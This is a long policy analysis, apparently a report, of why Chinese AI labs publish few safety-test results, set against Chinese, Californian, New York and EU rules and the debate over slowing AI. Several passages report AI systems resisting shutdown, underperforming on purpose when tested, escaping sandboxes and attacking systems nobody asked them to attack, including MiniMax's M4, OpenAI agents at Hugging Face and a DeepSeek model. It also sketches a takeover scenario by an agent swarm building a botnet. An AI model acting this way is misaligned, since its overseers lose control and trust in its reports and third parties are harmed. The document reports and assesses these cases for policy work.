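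Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Chinese companies have not signed, but doing so might not have changed SemiAnalysis' figures much, because the code requires companies to send their detailed safety reports to EU officials and to publish summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

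DeepSeek's new risk policy follows parts of the code closely, even though DeepSeek isn't known to have signed it. That may be sensible for a company that wants European customers but doesn't want to promise EU officials regular reports.

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced another set of company pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, at the AI summit in India in February 2026. They cover sharing insights from data and testing models in more languages, according to the Indian news site LatestLY. Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, welcomed them but wanted companies to go further. It is unclear whether any of the nine Chinese developers joined. Multilingual testing is useful because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages, but it doesn't necessarily measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.

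### Agreements between governments

Governments made their own commitments in the same summit's closing declaration. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gave these faint praise, calling them "not completely inconsequential" (Dawn, 2026). His comment was about governments' commitments, not those of companies such as Alibaba or OpenAI.

Ma reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The Chinese companies are not parties to the agreement, and China's support for the organisation does not commit any of them to publishing a safety test, although Ma presents the agreement alongside the recent disclosures by MiniMax and DeepSeek as if both were part of one movement towards responsible AI. China and the US have also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks,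 which might eventually lead to shared rules on testing but does not create a duty to disclose anything.

### Which companies broke a promise?

A low rate in SemiAnalysis' count does not by itself show that a company broke its commitments. The count includes models from 2021 to 2023, before any of these pledges existed, and no company promised to publish a result for every release in either the Seoul or the Chinese commitments. The case against Z.ai and MiniMax is stronger than against the other companies.

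Z.ai broke a clear promise by failing to publish a framework, but it has the longest record of publishing safety results among the nine. Its chief executive signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. None of the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it. Z.ai seems willing to discuss extreme risks and publish some results, but not to state in advance which results would stop a release.

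MiniMax appears to have broken the same promise, so outsiders have no standard for judging whether it should release M4's weights. MiniMax did disclose that M4 attacked the company's infrastructure, though the Chinese commitments did not require it to.

Alibaba probably met the literal terms of the Chinese commitments, but it disclosed less about safety after signing them. Its Qwen3 report left out the kind of safety comparison that its Qwen2 report had included.

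ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu have only four results between them for 302 releases, or 1.3%. This is a very poor record, but they could still satisfy the transparency promise with a general description of each model's limits and risks. Whether they kept the promise to test before every release or update is more important, and their publications don't show this. If they did test all those models, they could publish many more results with little extra effort.

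Moonshot and StepFun are not known to have signed any voluntary commitments. Moonshot still published before-and-after hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are more useful than anything the Chinese commitments would have required. Whether a company signed is therefore a poor guide to how much it discloses.

DeepSeek's record is harder to defend than Alibaba's. It released R1 in January 2025, the month after the alliance launched the Chinese commitments, and the launch paper included no safety results. The May 2025 update did very badly in CAISI's jailbreak tests. DeepSeek had promised to test its models before releasing or updating them. Either it did not test the update, its tests missed a well-known attack, or it released the model despite knowing about the weakness. All three would be concerning, but only the first would clearly break the promise.

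In December 2026, DeepSeek promised to publish model cards, which is a much firmer commitment than anything it signed with the alliance. If DeepSeek releases its next flagship model without a card, it will have broken its own written policy.

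## What the law requires in China, the United States and Europe

No Chinese AI rule appears to let a regulator fine DeepSeek if it releases its next flagship model without the model card it has promised. A large US developer that did the same with a big enough model could owe California up to $1 million. But China does require a company to pass a long series of tests before it can offer a chatbot to the public. The tests mostly concern what the chatbot says, and the results stay with the regulators.

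| Jurisdiction | Models covered | What the developer must test | Who sees the results | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generative AI services open to the public in China, whatever their size | Forbidden or harmful output, refusals, training data | Internet regulators | The name of each approved service |
| California (SB 53) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer chooses | The public; a state office also gets summaries about internal use | A safety framework, and a summary of results at launch |
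| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Nearly the same as California | Nearly the same as California | The public and a new state office | Nearly the same as California |
| US federal law | No statute | No statutory duty | Nobody, by statute | Nothing, by statute |
| European Union (AI Act) | General-purpose models; the strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risks, including by adversarial testing | The EU's AI Office | A summary of the training data; safety summaries only in some cases |

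### How a Chinese chatbot gets approved

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the filing system under rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. The rules cover only services open to the public and exclude research and development, as Teng (2023) reported for Hong Kong Free Press. A Chinese lab can therefore train a model and use it internally without filing anything. An earlier draft was much broader, and the legal scholar Jeremy Daum thought the change might mean that Beijing saw itself in an AI race.

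Before filing, the company tests itself against a list of 31 risks. They include undermining state power, discrimination, stealing trade secrets and violating privacy. The figures below come from the 2024 version of the testing standard, which the current national standard largely follows:

- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and tries at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
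- It also writes 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer, and tries at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.
- Staff check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand, and at least 98% must be acceptable.

The CAC's provincial office then runs its own tests and sends the application to Beijing. If the service passes, the CAC adds the service's name to a public list, along with the company and the date. The list had 346 services by the end of March 2025.

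Fernway's model Larch refused 96% of plainly harmful requests and wrongly refused 3% of harmless ones, so it would pass these tests if their questions were similar. The tests would not reveal that Larch had also broken into 4 of 20 practice computers.

A refusal rate for a named model is the kind of result SemiAnalysis counted. Every company with an approved chatbot must have one, so the nine developers could publish many more results without running new tests. These results would be better than what users get now, but their value would be limited because each company writes its own questions and can rely on keyword filters that people who download the model won't have. For open models, there may be no such test. Posting weights on a site like Hugging Face isn't clearly a service to the Chinese public, so a lab can probably do it without filing.

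Lee (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for the US think tank SCSP, that Chinese developers worry less about future dangerous capabilities than about violations involving politically sensitive content, which could ruin their business. The government has similar priorities. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. He began with political security, warning that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. A safety team with limited time will sensibly prioritize the tests its product must pass to launch.

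### Labels, companions and agents

China has added several binding rules since 2025, mostly about how people use AI. Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file data. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC has sanctioned apps that broke the labelling rules, including ByteDance's Jianying and Jimeng AI. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) also describes tougher enforcement, driven by labelling and new industry-specific rules. ByteDance was not penalised for its poor record of publishing safety results, because that record broke no rule.

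China's new regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. This is an issue of AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, the consultancy that tested a DeepSeek model. The issue also describes a 90-page report on AI agents in which a standards body identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. Because these standards are only proposals, they don't oblige MiniMax to test whether its agents will break out of a sandbox.

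China's revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 has a new article on AI that commits the government to improving risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight, as AI Safety in China reported. The article doesn't require developers to evaluate anything.

China's courts can also make companies pay for some harms. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines covering deepfakes, false information and price discrimination. A provider can be liable if it ignores a notice that its system has produced content infringing someone's rights, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). For AI software, a provider is liable for harm only if it is also at fault, according to Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (2026). The court's official commentary adds that developers and providers owe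 more care as their systems become more autonomous. Good test records would help a company facing a lawsuit over an agent, so the guidelines give companies some reason to test. They give companies much less reason to publish the results, since a bad result could help the plaintiff.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

China's most serious official treatment of frontier risks is a governance framework, not a law. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

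Chinese officials are aware that AI models may deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns of these risks and describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, did badly on purpose when they noticed a test, and broke out of test environments into real systems. Its preface raises the question of whether AI that improves itself could develop beyond human prediction and control.

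The document is also fair about open and closed models. It acknowledges the weaknesses of open weights but criticises closed models for being hard for outsiders to audit.

Mills is wrong to write that the framework "mandates" content and data controls. The presenter of a state television interview, reprinted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it guidance rather than compulsory law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, agreed but compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. That could matter a good deal in China, where companies have strong reasons to please their regulators. A longer version of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), mentions red lines for downloading and using open-source models. These are also guidance, and they concern what users do with a model more than what its developer must find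 out before releasing it.

The framework grades risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. These grades cannot legally stop a release because the entire framework is guidance. The framework's first priority is promoting AI innovation, ahead of preventing risks.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that compliance testing was incomplete and that China urgently needed regular professional tests of safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another expert in the same report described combining companies' self-assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. If the CAC made this combination compulsory for dangerous capabilities, Chinese law would require more outside checking than California's does.

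### Can a lab obey every Chinese rule without testing for dangerous capabilities?

SemiAnalysis claims that it can, and the claim seems right about the written rules. The filing tests cover content, the rules on labels and companions cover particular uses, the court guidelines apply after harm, and Framework 3.0 is voluntary.

Ethics review is the best candidate for an exception. AI Safety in China reported that China finalised a process in 2023 that requires some AI projects to undergo ethics review during research and development. The process therefore covers work that the filing rules exclude, and a review committee could ask whether a model might help someone make a weapon. But it applies only to certain kinds of AI and doesn't specify a test for hacking or biological weapons. The 2024 content standard also came close, as it told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people,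 copy itself, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

Chinese officials also regulate outside the written rules. They can summon a company and tell it what they want, and the public may never hear about it. Some of the nine developers may well have shown the government results on cyberattacks. Both SemiAnalysis' claim and the lack of published results are consistent with that.

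### What 102 Chinese texts say about frontier risks

SemiAnalysis also surveyed 102 texts by Chinese experts and officials. Technical scientists discussed frontier risks in 86% of their texts, and officials in 23% of theirs. Thirteen of the texts called for binding duties, and none of those proposals became a rule.

The gap between scientists and officials is large enough to take seriously, but the percentages depend on which texts SemiAnalysis chose. A scientist invited to write about AI safety has much more reason to mention loss of control than an official writing about AI in factories. The survey also measures what people wrote about, not what they believe or can get done. Lee's account still supports the general picture, describing a frontier-risk community in China with far less institutional power than the security and industrial ministries.

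The failure of all 13 proposals is limited evidence because, in every country, most proposed laws fail. California had no successful proposals in the winter of 2024 either, after its governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, but a less strict bill, SB 53, became law a year later.

China could follow a similar path. Its legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. One group of scholars has proposed a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities, and a team in Nanjing has written a third model law. SemiAnalysis describes the comprehensive law as shelved, which slightly overstates the case because it is still on the legislature's plan, but the law isn't close to passing. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance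 Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about version 2.0, argues that the CAC prefers to keep its influence by updating the framework yearly and hasn't hurried to make new binding law, which is also consistent with version 3.0.

### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Any developer of such a model has to publish basic information about it at launch. Developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year have much heavier duties:

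- They must publish a safety framework and follow it.
- When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the part outside evaluators played. A system card can serve as this report.
- They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

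All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its figures from this kind of definition.

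SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests and decide which results are too dangerous, so a company could comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it. It could also redact its reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, though it must describe what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The law's main strength is that it makes a company's own promises legally binding. In February 2026 the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that were also highly autonomous. Before 2026, such a dispute could not have led to a fine.

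New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that made it similar to SB 53. The main differences are that companies get 72 hours to report a safety incident, that a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and that a repeat violation can cost $3 million.

Congress has passed no equivalent federal law. The White House's approval system for frontier models, which followed Anthropic's Mythos, rests on presidential power, so a later president could drop it. It also lets officials look at a model without giving the public a system card.

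### The European Union

The AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless the provider can show otherwise, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the group. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

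The EU's requirements for what developers must test resemble California's, but its rules on who sees the results are closer to China's. The AI Act doesn't require companies to publish their safety evaluations, and the voluntary code of practice calls for public summaries only in some cases. A company could therefore give the AI Office an excellent report on biological weapons risks while telling its customers almost nothing.

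Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*). The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which gives DeepSeek's original R1 and most of Alibaba's first Qwen3 models another eight months.

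### Do these laws reach Chinese developers?

On paper, both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 can apply to Chinese labs. The AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and offering weights for download counts as doing so. A foreign provider of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU. Free open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. SB 53 doesn't limit its definition of a developer to US companies, and its definition of deployment includes giving others a model to modify or copy.

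The compute thresholds are a bigger obstacle. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter the model uses on a piece of text, multiplied by the number of pieces. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A successor trained with ten times as much computing power would be well over the EU threshold but only a third of the way to California's. The newest Chinese flagship models are larger than V3, and some have probably crossed the EU threshold, but it is much less clear that any has crossed California's.

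SB 53's revenue threshold excludes more companies. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu each have annual revenue far above $500 million. Z.ai and MiniMax were far below that in 2025, so neither would have had to publish a framework or risk results in 2026, however large their models were. If Fernway trained Larch with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and had annual revenue of $200 million, European law would require it to evaluate Larch for systemic risks, but SB 53 would require nothing.

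Relying on training compute to identify dangerous models is a weakness in the laws, and it leaves some of those models uncovered. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at hacking, and the amount of compute Z.ai used to train it makes no difference to its usefulness to a criminal. Compute is easy to measure before a model is finished, but compute thresholds will miss dangerous models more often as developers learn to train them with less of it.

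Enforcement would be harder still. The Commission could fine Alibaba, which has customers and offices in Europe, but it would struggle to collect from a start-up that only uploads model files. Italy's data-protection authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights. A developer can also try to avoid the EU altogether, as Tencent does by excluding it from the licence for Hunyuan-Large. That may shift the legal duties to any European firm that builds a product on the model anyway.

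European law may already have changed DeepSeek's behaviour. Four months after enforcement began in Europe, the company published its risk policy, which borrows from the EU code and promises model cards.

### How much of the disclosure gap does law explain?

Law explains little of how the gap began, because OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card almost three years before SB 53 took effect. SB 53 was in force for only the last eight and a half of the about 68 months that SemiAnalysis' count covers. For most of that period, a US lab could have obeyed every AI-specific law without running any dangerous-capability evaluations. The leading labs ran them and published the results anyway, because of their founders' worries, pressure from staff and researchers, and competition to look responsible.

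All nine Chinese developers work under the same national rules, but the start-ups' combined disclosure rate is about eight times Tencent's, which suggests that the rules alone don't determine how much a developer discloses.

The law probably matters more for future disclosure. A company covered by SB 53's main duties would now be breaking the law if it published a frontier model's card six weeks late, as xAI did with Grok 4. US labs have dropped some of their promises to pause, but they can't legally drop the launch report, so California's requirement may be most useful if commercial pressure gets worse.

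Chinese law has probably influenced what the labs test more than how much they test. The labs built question banks and keyword filters because the CAC required them. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that Chinese rules at least as strong as California's SB 53 would make Beijing's calls for international cooperation more credible to US leaders. Such rules would have that effect, but China shouldn't copy SB 53's thresholds. A Chinese law with the same thresholds would have exempted DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and let most of the start-ups publish no risk results.

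## Reactions to the report

None of the nine companies appears to have replied publicly to SemiAnalysis' count. The summaries of the Reuters story by China Economic Review and ПРАЙМ contain no comment from any of them, though summaries often omit such comments. Silence would be likely whether the count was right or wrong, because a company like Tencent, with one result for 133 releases, gains little by drawing attention to it. Still, a company that thought SemiAnalysis had missed its documents could easily have posted links to them, and none seems to have done so, which is slight evidence that the count isn't badly wrong.

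Reuters covered the count on 9 October 2026, the day after it appeared, and some headlines soon went well beyond the finding. ПРАЙМ's headline that same day was that Chinese AI giants were hiding the truth about their safety tests. Antipov's headline on 12 October was that China had thrown out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. SemiAnalysis had found that results were missing, not that companies had concealed bad ones, and Antipov's own article explains that they may have tested privately. China had no rules on dangerous capabilities to throw out, and it had issued stronger safety guidance on 14 September.

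### The dispute over slowing AI development

SemiAnalysis joined an argument that had started in mid-September. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

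He proposed that companies keep training models but take longer to align and safeguard each one, with outside evaluators confirming that they had done so. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models are worth studying, in his view, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

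China makes that extra year difficult. In June, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the US lead at six to nine months, according to Axios. If US labs took a year longer and Chinese labs kept their pace, the US would end up three to six months behind. The loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese labs learn a lot from American models and would have less to learn from, but nobody knows how much smaller. Amodei wants to keep the US lead, so his plan depends heavily on what China does. In its last step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and compliance can be verified.

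*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Anthropic's plan to slow AI development. Others thought the plan would hand China the lead. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made that case on 16 September and praised Donald Trump's instincts on the subject.

On 13 September, Bauschard (2026) agreed in *The Race to What?* that the US could not simply stop while China continued, but he found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He questioned how a small advantage in models would become military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asked why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, anyone should assume that the US would still control it.

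The last question is hard for anyone who wants to race and also fears losing control of AI. Winning is worth much less if the winner can't control what it builds. An uncontrolled Chinese model would threaten Americans as well as Chinese people, which gives both countries a reason to want an agreement.

SemiAnalysis argued on 8 October that Beijing would not slow down. Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the risks depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models, and on whether they will hold one back when something looks wrong. If he is right, the practices of Chinese labs are part of the risk even if those labs never take the lead.

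The second essay also proposed five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

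According to Ma, Amodei added on 6 December that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. If SemiAnalysis is right about Beijing, that condition will not be met.

### Does low disclosure mean that China won't slow down?

SemiAnalysis seems to argue that a US plan that depends on Chinese restraint will fail. Its reasoning appears to be that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, no rule makes them test for dangerous capabilities, and officials seldom write about frontier risks, so nothing in the Chinese system would hold back a powerful model until someone had shown it was safe. It also seems to hold that Beijing has shown little interest in changing this.

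The disclosure count is the weakest part of this case because it measures what companies publish, while the conclusion is about what a government would agree to. The Chinese government has never required labs to publish dangerous-capability results, so disclosure would probably be low even if the government were willing to slow down.

A rough calculation shows how little the count should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Beijing would join a slowdown that both sides could verify. Suppose they also think that disclosure this low was 95% likely if Beijing is unwilling and 80% likely if it is willing. After seeing the count, they should put the chance that Beijing is willing at

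(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.16 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 17%.

The inputs are guesses, but the count doesn't matter much unless they are quite extreme. Lowering the probability from 20% to 5% would require believing that, under a willing government, there was only a 20% chance of disclosure this poor.

Disclosure is also a poor guide to whether American companies would slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic published far more than anyone in China while releasing stronger models as fast as they could, and they weakened their promises to pause as their system cards got longer. Musk welcomed Amodei's proposal two months after the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade. Praising an essay did not commit him to anything, so it isn't much evidence that he would slow down, but it is no worse than a system card as evidence of willingness. The institute also failed DeepSeek and France's Mistral,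 and concluded that inadequate safety was a global problem rather than a regional one.

The Soviet Union was extremely secretive about its nuclear forces in the 1970s but still signed treaties limiting them. Those treaties worked partly because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Limits on AI would be harder to verify this way, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether its computers are training a dangerous model or running a shopping app.

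Secrecy therefore gives much more reason to doubt that anyone could verify a Chinese slowdown than that Beijing would agree to one. Outsiders would need access to the labs, perhaps like METR's access to Anthropic, and none of the nine Chinese developers appears to allow that now. Chinese labs would presumably want the same assurance about American labs.

Chinese policy provides better evidence for SemiAnalysis' conclusion. Antipov reports that a state plan aims to raise adoption of new smart devices and AI agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. A government with those targets will not want to frighten people away from AI. But China could meet these adoption targets with models well short of the frontier. A limit on releases of ordinary agents would conflict with the targets much more than a limit on the largest training runs would.

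Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than one of their own research priorities. This supports SemiAnalysis on one point, since labs with that attitude are unlikely to slow down voluntarily. It also suggests that they would slow down if Beijing told them to. Whether they do would then depend almost entirely on the government, and the disclosure record of 857 models is a poor guide to the government's intentions.

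SemiAnalysis is probably right that Beijing won't slow down on its own. A country that is behind has little reason to slow down, especially when the proposal comes from an American executive who wants the US to stay ahead. It is less clear whether Beijing would accept a mutual limit with real inspection.

### Chinese views of the American calls to slow down

The state-run Global Times treats US executives' calls for a slowdown mostly as a business strategy. On 18 September it published an article under a headline about how these calls "actually pose real risks". The headline of a commentary related to Ma's 8 December article described Amodei's position as self-interest. In Ma's article, Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications accuses Amodei of using security as a tool and applying zero-sum logic to risks that everyone shares.

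The charge of self-interest has some substance. Anthropic is at or near the front, and a limit on every company's pace protects whoever is ahead. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the US lead. Karpf, an American critic, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote the first essay. Investors don't seem to have seen the second essay as a sacrifice. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

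Someone who benefits from warning about a danger may still be right about it. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face. Ma complains that some people "hype so-called safety risks" of open-source models, especially Chinese ones, but the same article describes MiniMax's M4 escaping from a sandbox and attacking the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax plans to put that model's weights online, so it had no obvious reason to invent a risk to help Anthropic.

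Zhu Songchun, who left a professorship in California to lead an AI institute in Beijing, has also expressed doubts about US labs' motives. One can test these doubts, at least partly, by looking at what the labs do to their own disadvantage. Anthropic postponed its next training run while its rivals were free to continue, and it let METR publish the judgement that Anthropic's risk report was far from adequate. A company that only wanted to hold back competitors would have done neither. Zhu could fairly reply that a reputation for safety is also worth money, and that a delay of several weeks is a small sacrifice for it.

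An editorial in the Chinese journal *National Science Review* called reliance on developers' self-control an illusion. Zeng Yi, a leading Chinese researcher on AI ethics and safety, co-wrote it in April 2026, five months before Amodei's first essay. Its argument is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and the record of voluntary commitments mostly supports it. Z.ai and MiniMax never published the frameworks they had promised, and the leading US labs retreated from their promises to pause.

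Karpf raises the same problem when he asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants binding laws and outside evaluators. The editorial's criticism applies more to Anthropic's 14-day wait, which the company could drop next year. It also applies to DeepSeek's risk policy, under which a committee of company staff decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

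Chinese founders have discussed restraint as well. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, addressed safety constraints in a letter in July 2026. By early September his company, now called Z.ai, had briefly held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons, which suggests that at least some Chinese labs consider slowing a release. But Z.ai later released the weights, and Tang had also promised that China would match Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year. Like most American lab leaders, he seems to take the dangers seriously and to race anyway.

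Another Chinese argument, which several people made to Asia Society, is that US limits on computing power undermine safety by leaving labs with fewer resources for testing. This is a weak explanation for missing simple tests, such as refusal benchmarks, which need very little computing power compared with training. The argument is stronger for long hacking evaluations, in which a model may work for hours on each of hundreds of attempts. Even then, a lab that got more chips would probably use most of them for training.

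In the same conversations, people at the conference most often asked the US to remove Chinese companies from its trade blacklists. They described this as a small concession for Washington and highly symbolic for Beijing. The US could offer it in exchange for published dangerous-capability tests. Such a deal would be much easier to negotiate than a slowdown, and it would help show whether either side keeps its word.

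### Did the count prompt the later disclosures?

Moonshot, Tencent, MiniMax and DeepSeek all announced safety measures within eight weeks of SemiAnalysis' count, but none is known to have mentioned it. Ma's article, which presents the changes as a trend across the industry, doesn't mention SemiAnalysis either, and Liu calls the tighter rules "self-initiated". A state newspaper would be unlikely to credit an American firm that criticises China, so the omission is weak evidence that the report had no influence. But several other events could also explain the announcements.

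| Date in 2026 | Event | What it could help explain |
|---|---|---|
| July | Chinese authorities start building a safety benchmark | More attention to testing in general |
| 2 August | The EU begins enforcing its rules on general-purpose models | DeepSeek's policy, which borrows from the EU code |
| By early September | Z.ai delays GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety | Similar caution at rival labs |
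| 7 September | China's top court issues guidelines on liability for AI | More careful testing of agents |
| 14 September | China issues its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | DeepSeek's attention to loss of control |
| 8 October | SemiAnalysis publishes its count | DeepSeek's promise of model cards |
| October | China proposes export controls covering AI for hacking | Limits on hacking ability at Moonshot, Tencent and MiniMax |
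| 28 October | AsiaOne reports a Chinese safety group's tests of DeepSeek's latest model | DeepSeek's attention to loss of control |

Z.ai's delay is the best evidence that the change began before the count. Its rivals didn't need an American newsletter to suggest the idea.

Some of the other events are weaker explanations than their timing suggests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes the state benchmark as addressing concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which have little to do with Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data. The court's guidelines, which Yablonskaya describes, give companies a reason to test their agents but little reason to publish the results.

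The count also doesn't explain the content of the disclosures very well. A company that wanted to look better in SemiAnalysis' next count could run an automatic refusal test on all its models and post the scores in a table. If Alibaba did this for the eight Qwen3 models, and none of them already had a result, its number of releases with results would rise from seven to 15 in a few days. The known disclosures instead mostly concern hacking ability and the release of weights, as one would expect from companies whose models had become alarmingly good at hacking.

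SemiAnalysis' figures were embarrassing for all nine companies, but Ma's list of companies with new restrictions or policies leaves out ByteDance, Baidu and StepFun. ByteDance and Baidu had disclosure rates between those of Tencent and Alibaba, so the count should have embarrassed them about as much. This suggests that embarrassment was not the main cause of the changes, though the comparison involves only a few companies, and some may have responded in ways that Ma missed.

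DeepSeek is the lab most likely to have changed its safety disclosure because of the report. SemiAnalysis found no safety documentation at launch for R1, V3.1 or V4, and eight weeks later DeepSeek promised a model card with every general-purpose model. Its policy also covers cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, on which Chinese labs had published very little.

However, the EU's code covers those risks too, and a company that wanted European customers had reason to follow it before October. DeepSeek may also have been responding to tests of its latest model, which AsiaOne reported on 28 October. The tests found that the model could disable software meant to shut it down, and DeepSeek's policy includes resistance to shutdown in its definition of loss of control. The policy came out 36 days after AsiaOne's article. That timing fits a response to the tests slightly better than a response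 to the count, but it would also fit if DeepSeek had been drafting the policy since the summer.

The hacking restrictions most likely came about because the models became more dangerous and both companies and regulators noticed. European law is at least as plausible a cause of DeepSeek's policy as the SemiAnalysis report. The count may have led some companies to publicise measures they had already planned, or to publish a little sooner. Dated drafts or an account from someone inside DeepSeek could settle the question, but neither appears to be public.
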